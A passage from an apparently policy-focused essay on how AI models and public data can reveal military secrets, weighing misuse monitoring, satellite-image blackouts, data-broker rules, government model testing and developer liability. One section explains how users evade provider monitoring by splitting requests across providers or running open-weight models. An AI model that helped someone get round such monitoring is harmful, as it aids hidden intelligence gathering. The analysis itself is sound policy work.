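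Human review greatly improves this. In a hypothetical case, reviewers recognise 90 percent of the malicious users they see and clear 99 percent of the innocent ones.

| Stage | Malicious users still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | Share who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitor | 99 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| First human review | 89 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| Second review, equally accurate | 80 | About 10 | 89% |

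After one review, a flagged user is still much more likely to be innocent than malicious. The figure for the second review holds only if that review uses new evidence, such as what the linked accounts were doing, because a second person reading the same conversation will often make the same mistake as the first.

Reviewing 100,000 cases at ten minutes each would also take about 17,000 hours, or the work of ten people for a year. If the monitor flagged that many cases every month, the developer would need about 120 reviewers. A monitor with a higher threshold for flagging users might catch 80 of the 100 malicious users and flag only 10,000 innocent ones. It would miss 19 more real cases but spare 90,000 people from having a stranger read their conversations. For most secrets, the higher threshold is probably better.

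A developer's response should depend on how far the review has gone. An automatic flag is enough reason for a person to look at the requests, and possibly for the model to give less specific answers in the meantime. A developer shouldn't close an account because of a flag alone. It also shouldn't report anyone to a government after only the first review, when eleven out of twelve such reports would be wrong.

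### Privacy and journalists

To connect requests made weeks apart, a developer has to store them. These records include people's questions about illnesses, divorces and debts, which makes them a target for thieves and governments. The records are also subject to the mosaic effect. For example, a list of everyone who has asked about a particular air base would interest both the air force that uses the base and that air force's enemies.

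The developer can reduce the risk by keeping suspicion scores and short summaries instead of whole conversations, storing names separately until a group of requests passes a threshold, and deleting everything after a fixed period. But a summary may leave out the detail that would have cleared someone, and a short retention period makes it harder to detect information being collected slowly.

The arithmetic above used the same false-alarm rate for every innocent user, which makes the monitor look better than it is. A reporter investigating an air raid asks about one unit for weeks, collects flight records and wants exact times, which are the signals in the table. If 20,000 reporters and researchers work this way and the monitor flags a quarter of them, 5,000 of the false alarms will come from that small group. Each review could expose an unpublished story or a source's name to a company's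 staff.

Developers could let news organisations and researchers register so that reviewers know what to expect, but freelancers and reporters under hostile governments may not dare to register. Reviewers therefore need training to recognise investigative work. If a conversation concerns past events, reviewers should close the case without reading further. Users who lose access should be able to appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the first decision.

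### Whom to tell

Suppose the developer finishes its reviews and believes that somebody has worked out when the signals company will sail. The developer could tell the Army, but a report that names the user may identify a reporter to the institution the reporter is investigating. Warning only the US government would also favour one country's secrets, as would refusing only questions about American ships.

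The developer can often report a weakness without identifying the person who found it. For example, it could tell the Army that a leave calendar and a freight booking together reveal a sailing date. The Army could then change the date or withdraw the calendar, which would protect the soldiers from anyone else who might combine the same records. Security researchers report software flaws similarly. But if only one person could have had both documents, describing them in the warning would identify that person.

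The developer should give a user's name to the authorities only under a valid legal order, or when there is strong evidence of an imminent threat to life. It should then send the minimum information needed to whoever can protect the people at risk. If the government asking for the name is the danger, for example because it is hunting a dissident, the developer should resist as far as the law allows. The developer should also publish how many reports it makes and to which governments, as many technology companies already do for government data requests.

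### Work that no developer sees

Developers can't monitor requests to an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. A foreign intelligence service already has a good reason to use such a model, because questions sent to a model hosted by an American company would show the company what the service was looking for.

Work divided among several providers causes a similar problem. Each provider sees only a few ordinary questions, and the user combines the answers elsewhere. Providers could share warning signs, such as the technical details of accounts that a human reviewer has confirmed as malicious. Sharing every user's conversations would reveal more, but it would also put much of the world's chatbot conversations in one place, where a single theft would expose them all. Monitoring is therefore most likely to catch people who are careless or who depend on one company's best model.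 Changing its own records protects the signals company better against a capable state than monitoring does.

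## Choosing rules for developers, data sellers and publishers

The Army can change its own records, but other people hold much of the data that could expose the signals company. Phone apps report where soldiers are, satellites photograph their base, and tracking sites follow the freighter that carries their vehicles. Legislators can regulate the people who collect this data, the brokers who sell it, the developers who build models, or the people who use the results.

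Every such rule also affects reporters, arms-control monitors and war-crimes investigators, who depend on the same data. Before accepting that drawback, legislators should check what the rule would have changed in a past case.

### Aircraft identities

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs two privacy programmes for aircraft owners. One requires tracking companies that use the FAA's data feed to hide any aircraft on a list. The other lets owners broadcast a temporary code that doesn't match the public register, but only in American airspace. A 2024 law also lets private owners ask the FAA to withhold their names and addresses from the public.

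These programmes don't bind hobbyists with cheap receivers, so websites that rely on hobbyists can keep showing a listed aircraft. They would have made little difference in June 2025, when trackers followed the decoy B-2s using a refuelling notice, tanker tracks and radio calls.

However, they could also have helped conceal the CIA's secret prisoner transfers. Reporters linked the planes to the agency partly by looking up the registered owners, which turned out to be shell companies. The story would have been harder to establish if those companies had been able to hide their names. The FAA could avoid this problem by hiding people's home addresses and leaving company names public.

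### Satellite images during the Iran war

The US Commerce Department licenses private imaging satellites and can order operators to stop photographing an area or selling pictures of it for national security reasons. In 2001 the National Imagery and Mapping Agency got the same result by buying exclusive rights to all images of Afghanistan from Ikonos, a commercial satellite, according to a timeline by KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website.

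During the Iran war, the US government asked satellite imagery companies to withhold images of the Middle East. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in April that Washington had issued no direct orders. Planet Labs, a Californian company, first delayed its images of the region by 96 hours, then by 14 days. On 4 April it said it would withhold them indefinitely because of the government's request to all imagery companies (Shakil, 2026). This applied to images taken since about 9 March. Planet described the request as voluntary in an email to customers quoted by Columbia Journalism Review.

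That word is generous, because the US government is these companies' largest customer. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) makes this point in its summary of a New York Times opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. The limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Vantor, another American supplier, had imposed restrictions earlier, but said it was following its own policies. In July Planet restored access to about 250,000 images, which showed damage to almost 800 military sites in Iran, according to Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* ("250,000 images show the scale of destruction in Iran", 2026).

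The blackout probably did little to keep satellite images from Iran. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post got around the blackout by using images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published. The newspaper worked out the locations shown in 128 of these images and checked 109 of them against pictures from Sentinel-2, a European public satellite. It found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Iran has one high-resolution satellite of its own, and The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* concludes that China and Russia probably supplied more images. Militarnyi reports that, according to Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, Chinese companies quickly offered images of places after American companies stopped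 selling them.

The government could reply that an enemy who gets fewer pictures, or gets them later, is still worse off. A base doesn't move, so an old picture is enough to aim at it, but a fresh one shows where aircraft are parked today and whether the last missile hit. This is a good argument for a delay of days or weeks, but a poor one for withholding a picture from March until July.

The blackout limited public scrutiny of the war. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* points out that the New York Times used satellite images to confirm the American strike on the school in Minab. The strike came in February, before the period the blackout covered. If it had come a month later, investigators without another supplier might have had to wait until July for images. According to Militarnyi, early images also showed more damage to American bases than the Trump administration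 had acknowledged. The blackout therefore protected officials from embarrassment, whether or not it also protected troops.

Arms control also depends on commercial satellite images. In 2021 American researchers used Planet's images to find more than 100 unannounced missile silos under construction in a Chinese desert. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses commercial images to watch nuclear sites, and Iran's are among those it most needs to see.

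A better rule would be a published order that delays images by 14 days and expires unless officials renew it. The order should cover a broad region, because a small one would draw attention to whatever was inside it. Congress has a chance to write such a rule. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs fear the plan will give officials more leverage over what the public sees.

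American rules can do little once foreign companies sell the same thing. A US law limits how much detail American companies can show in images of Israel. KeepTrack notes that regulators relaxed the limit from 2 metres to 0.4 after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already offered sharper images. Allies will sometimes cooperate with American restrictions, but China and Russia have no reason to. Kelevitch reports that the European Union's export controls have delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American request.

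### China's limits on ship and map data

China restricts far more. After its Data Security Law took effect in 2021, Chinese companies with onshore receivers largely stopped sending ship positions abroad. Within weeks, foreign tracking firms were getting about 90 percent fewer signals from Chinese waters. Surveyors need official approval, and Chinese public maps use a coordinate system that shifts places by up to several hundred metres.

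These rules apply to companies in China and foreigners who work there. They don't cover satellites, which can still pick up ships' signals, although less reliably in crowded ports. The sudden loss of data made it harder for shipping firms to see queues at Chinese ports during a worldwide supply crisis. It would also hinder anyone checking whether a ship was breaking sanctions.

Blanking out sensitive sites on a map can reveal where they are, just as switching off transponders only before a raid can reveal that one is coming. In 2020 journalists noticed that Baidu, a Chinese internet company, showed blank squares on its maps over known detention camps in Xinjiang. They checked other blank squares against satellite images and identified more than 260 suspected camps and prisons.

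### The sale of personal data

Two recent U.S. rules limit who can buy data about Americans: the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 and a Justice Department rule on bulk data that took effect in April 2025.

| | 2024 Act | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Data brokers selling information they did not collect directly from the person | American people and companies |
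| What it forbids | Selling sensitive data, including precise location and military status, to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to companies they control | Selling bulk sensitive data to those four countries, Cuba or Venezuela, or to people and companies tied to them |
| Minimum size | None | More than 1,000 devices for location data; none for listed government sites or data marketed as being about government staff |
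| Main gap | A front company in another country | Sales inside the United States; buyers elsewhere only have to promise not to resell to the six countries |

An experiment Sherman ran before either rule existed shows how much these gaps matter. With Pentagon funding, his team set up one website that looked American and another that looked Singaporean, then approached US data brokers. The team bought health, financial and contact details of thousands of serving military personnel for as little as 12 cents each, with almost no checks on the buyer. Some of the data covered only people at bases known to house special forces.

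Today a broker would have to make the Singaporean buyer promise not to pass the data to China, but a Chinese intelligence service using that website would sign the promise anyway. The American website would not have to promise anything. Foreign brokers are another gap. A Lithuanian broker reportedly gathered the 3 billion location points that exposed bases in Germany, though journalists got them through an American one. A Lithuanian company selling directly to a buyer in Beijing would mostly fall outside the 2025 rule. Senator Wyden still found data from military sites on sale in September 2026, more than a year after both rules took effect.

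Sherman wants Congress to pass a broad privacy law covering everyone, with strong limits on data brokers. This is the right approach, because a broker can't tell who is behind a well-made front company. If nobody may sell a phone's movements, the front company can't buy them. A broad law would also protect reporters, whose phones can show when they met a source. It would cost app makers some advertising income, and investigators, who sometimes buy data themselves, would lose access to some of it. The team that identified the Russian agents who followed opposition leader Alexei Navalny relied partly on phone and travel records from Russia's black market.

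Brokers would probably challenge a broad law as a limit on free speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, and treated sharing information as speech. But the Court objected partly because Vermont let many others use the same records, and suggested that a law allowing disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances would be easier to defend.

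Even a perfect privacy law would leave many clues to military activity in public view. Sherman reproduces a GAO list of clues that a unit is about to deploy, including a school announcing that pupils will make patriotic signs for departing soldiers, local news of reserve transport units activating, and a sudden silence on social media. A law broad enough to prevent these would have to censor schools and newspapers.

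### Government tests of new models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a way for the US government to examine AI models before release. The Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They also had to decide what score makes a system a "covered frontier model". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days.

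The order does not formally require developers to take part. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order disclaims any authority to create a licensing requirement. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls the framework voluntary in form but observes that the government manages the review period.

AI companies made separate voluntary commitments in September. Nothing published so far suggests that either scheme involves testing for mosaic inference. The order's benchmarks concern hacking, but the details are classified, so outsiders can't rule out other tests. Leading developers' safety policies typically don't list the ability to find military units as a dangerous capability. The closest published work is Anthropic's test of matching accounts and locating homes, which measured skills an attacker would need but not the ability to infer an operation.

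A review of this kind would not have changed the best-known case, in which Grok named 28 February as the date of the attack on Iran. If officials had examined Grok for 30 days beforehand, they would have found no dangerous secret, because Grok was guessing.

Testing for mosaic inference would still be worthwhile if the government used invented operations, as in the protocol described earlier. But a developer would find a high score hard to act on. It can train a model to refuse questions about hacking tools, but inferring a deployment takes the same general reasoning as planning a holiday from a calendar and a ferry timetable. The Army could make better use of the results, because they would show which of its records to change. Officials should therefore use the test to check their own secrecy, not as a condition for releasing a model. That would also remove a temptation to demand refusals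 on subjects that merely embarrass them.

### Holding developers responsible

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thinks developers must guard their models against exploitation. Two days after Trump signed the June order, he said companies had a responsibility "to be careful and thoughtful about what they're doing" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He praised OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic" for agreeing to let the government examine models for 30 days.

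Michael was talking about "cyber weapons" such as Anthropic's Mythos, and the argument is strong for those. A developer can run an attack on a test computer, see whether it works and fix the safeguards before release. But it can't check whether its model has inferred a military secret if it doesn't know the secret. The Pentagon knows the secret and controls many of the revealing records, so it is better placed to prevent the inference.

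If Congress made developers liable whenever a model helped someone infer a military secret, their safest course would be to refuse nearly all questions about armed forces, because they couldn't tell which answers would expose a secret. A reporter investigating an air raid would lose a research tool, while a foreign intelligence service could switch to an open-weight model.

A law against drawing conclusions from published facts would also face a constitutional objection, because it would restrict speech by its content. American courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as protected speech, but people have a right to receive information. Judges would probably scrutinize such a law more closely than a privacy law, because it would apply to political reporting.

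Congress could more safely regulate how developers work, with rules they can follow without knowing what the Army is hiding. It could require them to publish which categories of military questions their models refuse, report government requests to block a subject, and give users a way to appeal.

### "Mind the Gap" and open-weight models

In 2024, most debate about dangerous models concerned chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that this distracted from the military use of AI for surveillance and targeting, which was already killing people. It cites Israeli systems such as Lavender, which used personal data to select targets in Gaza. Those systems were not language models, but the paper treats them as a precedent for what commercial models might do.

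Developers train commercial models on personal information from websites and data brokers. Khlaaf and colleagues argued that restricting the release of a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, doesn't keep this information safe, because an adversary can extract some of it by questioning the model. A threshold based on computing power doesn't keep it safe either, they argued, since small models built for one military task can work better than large general ones. They concluded that developers may need to remove personal data from training, and that militaries may need to keep their systems separate from commercial models.

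Most policy changes since then have not gone the way they wanted. President Trump revoked the order containing the computing threshold in January 2025. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals to run eight companies' AI on its classified networks. Those deals bring the two together rather than keeping them apart.

Khlaaf and colleagues noted that the 2024 order behind the bulk-data rule did not extend to AI models. The Justice Department's final rule narrows that gap. In one of its examples, a company may not knowingly give a buyer in China access to a chatbot that can reproduce the bulk health records in its training data. But the example is about copying records, and it doesn't address a model that deduces a soldier's posting from other facts without ever having been given the soldier's file.

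Newer evidence also weakens the case for focusing rules on training data. In Chen and colleagues' study of profiling, models did badly when they relied on memory but well when they could search the web, so removing personal data from training would have done little to stop their agent. Removing it would still reduce the leaks that Khlaaf and colleagues describe, but limits on the sale and publication of data now matter more.

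The paper's reasons for doubting restrictions on model weights have held up better. The United States has no general ban on publishing weights, and a new ban would not affect copies already downloaded or models from other countries. A ban might slow some attackers for a while, mainly at tasks such as working out where a photograph was taken, where Kimi K3 did much worse than Anthropic's best model. It would also take away a tool that reporters and arms-control monitors can run on their own computers, without showing a company which leaked document or missile base they are studying.

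### When governments draw inferences about their own citizens

The governments that fear the mosaic effect also use it. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Supreme Court extended the warrant rule from *Carpenter* to location records covering much shorter periods. But federal agencies maintain that they don't need a warrant to buy location data from a broker. Critics call this the *commercial-data loophole*.

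The loophole covers a lot of data. According to Just Security, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the armed forces have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon doesn't count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance, so a contract that forbids mass domestic surveillance may still allow a model to analyse data the Pentagon has bought.

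Language models make the purchases more revealing. Older software mostly linked records that shared a name or phone number, whereas a model can identify people from what they write and how they write it. An official can also use a model to search a data set for people with a given characteristic, such as being likely to join a protest. Some of the answers will be wrong, and Just Security cites a study in which five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 to 60 percent. A false match could put someone on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge.

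This kind of abuse has a precedent. During the Vietnam War, while Purple Dragon's teams were studying how the enemy pieced together American plans, an Army programme kept files on at least 100,000 Americans and used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and anti-war groups. Far fewer people would be needed to do the same work with a model and purchased data.

Current rules give agencies much discretion. A 2024 framework for purchased data provides extra protection for "sensitive" data but lets each agency decide what qualifies. An agency that judges its purchases one at a time could approve two data sets that look harmless separately but together show where someone prays and whom they meet. In June 2026 the Trump administration replaced President Biden's rules on AI in national security with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties but doesn't explain how to ensure it, according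 to Just Security.

In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) finds a different fault in the rules. Executive Order 12333, which has governed American intelligence since 1981, and its guidelines treat information as separate records. An agency collects a record, searches it under certain conditions and deletes it after a limited time. Guidance from November 2024 applies these duties to any model that an agency trains further on protected data about Americans.

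An agency that trains a model on a million reports may later have to delete one of them. It can easily remove the report from a database, but nobody can reliably remove the report's influence from the model's weights, so the agency might have to discard the whole model. Feldman expects cautious agencies to buy commercial models instead of training their own, even though they can't inspect how companies trained them. He would judge a model by what its user sees, and proposes a *safe harbour*, an exemption from some of these duties, for models that demonstrably don't memorise records and that filter personal details out of their answers.

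Feldman is right that the deletion rule fits models badly. But his safe harbour addresses only memorised records, and he doesn't discuss inferences about citizens. A model could pass every memorisation test and still infer from purchased data that a particular woman is organising a protest. Judging models by their answers is a good principle, and it should cover correct inferences as well as copied text.

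The government already accepts this principle when it protects itself, since it may classify a combination of facts that are harmless individually. Congress could give citizens similar protection by requiring agencies to get a warrant before searching purchased data for any fact they would need a warrant to obtain directly. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have provided some of this protection by stopping agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate didn't take it up. The act could have blocked warrantless purchases of Americans' location data collected through the prayer app.

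Intelligence officials would object that they can't always name a suspect before they search, which justifies an exception for emergencies. They would also object that foreign spies can buy the same data freely, but that is a better argument for restricting sales to all buyers. Congress should also let the Pentagon search purchased data for its own exposed bases, as Senator Wyden has asked its inspector general to do, provided nobody uses the results to investigate the people found there.

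### The options compared

The most useful measures remove data from the market or limit what the government does with it. Measures that hide public events or restrict reasoning do more harm, and a capable adversary can usually get around them. The table lists the options roughly from most to least worthwhile.

| Option | Effect on secrets | Press freedom | Treaty verification | War-crimes evidence |
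|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban most sales of precise location data | Would cut off most of the phone trails from bases, but not requests through phone networks | Protects sources | Little effect | Investigators lose some data they could buy |
| Require warrants to search purchased data about citizens | None against foreign states; protects citizens | Protects sources | No effect | No effect |
| Test models on invented operations | Shows the military which records to change | No effect if the test can't block a release | No effect | No effect |
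| Hide aircraft owners' home addresses | Little for military flights | Small cost if company names stay public | Little effect | Small cost |
| Delay satellite images by 14 days under a published order | Hides current positions from some buyers | Later reporting | Small delay | Evidence arrives two weeks late |
| Withhold satellite images indefinitely | Probably little in the Iran war | Officials' claims go unchecked | Analysts can miss new weapons sites | Evidence may arrive months late or never |
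| Restrict ship and map data as China does | Some, but satellites fill gaps and blanks attract attention | High cost | High cost | High cost |
| Ban the release of open-weight models | Little, because copies and foreign models remain | Reporters lose private tools | Monitors lose private tools | Investigators lose private tools |
| Make developers liable for inferred secrets | Little against states with their own models | Models refuse legitimate military questions | Models refuse to analyse weapons sites | Models refuse to analyse air strikes |
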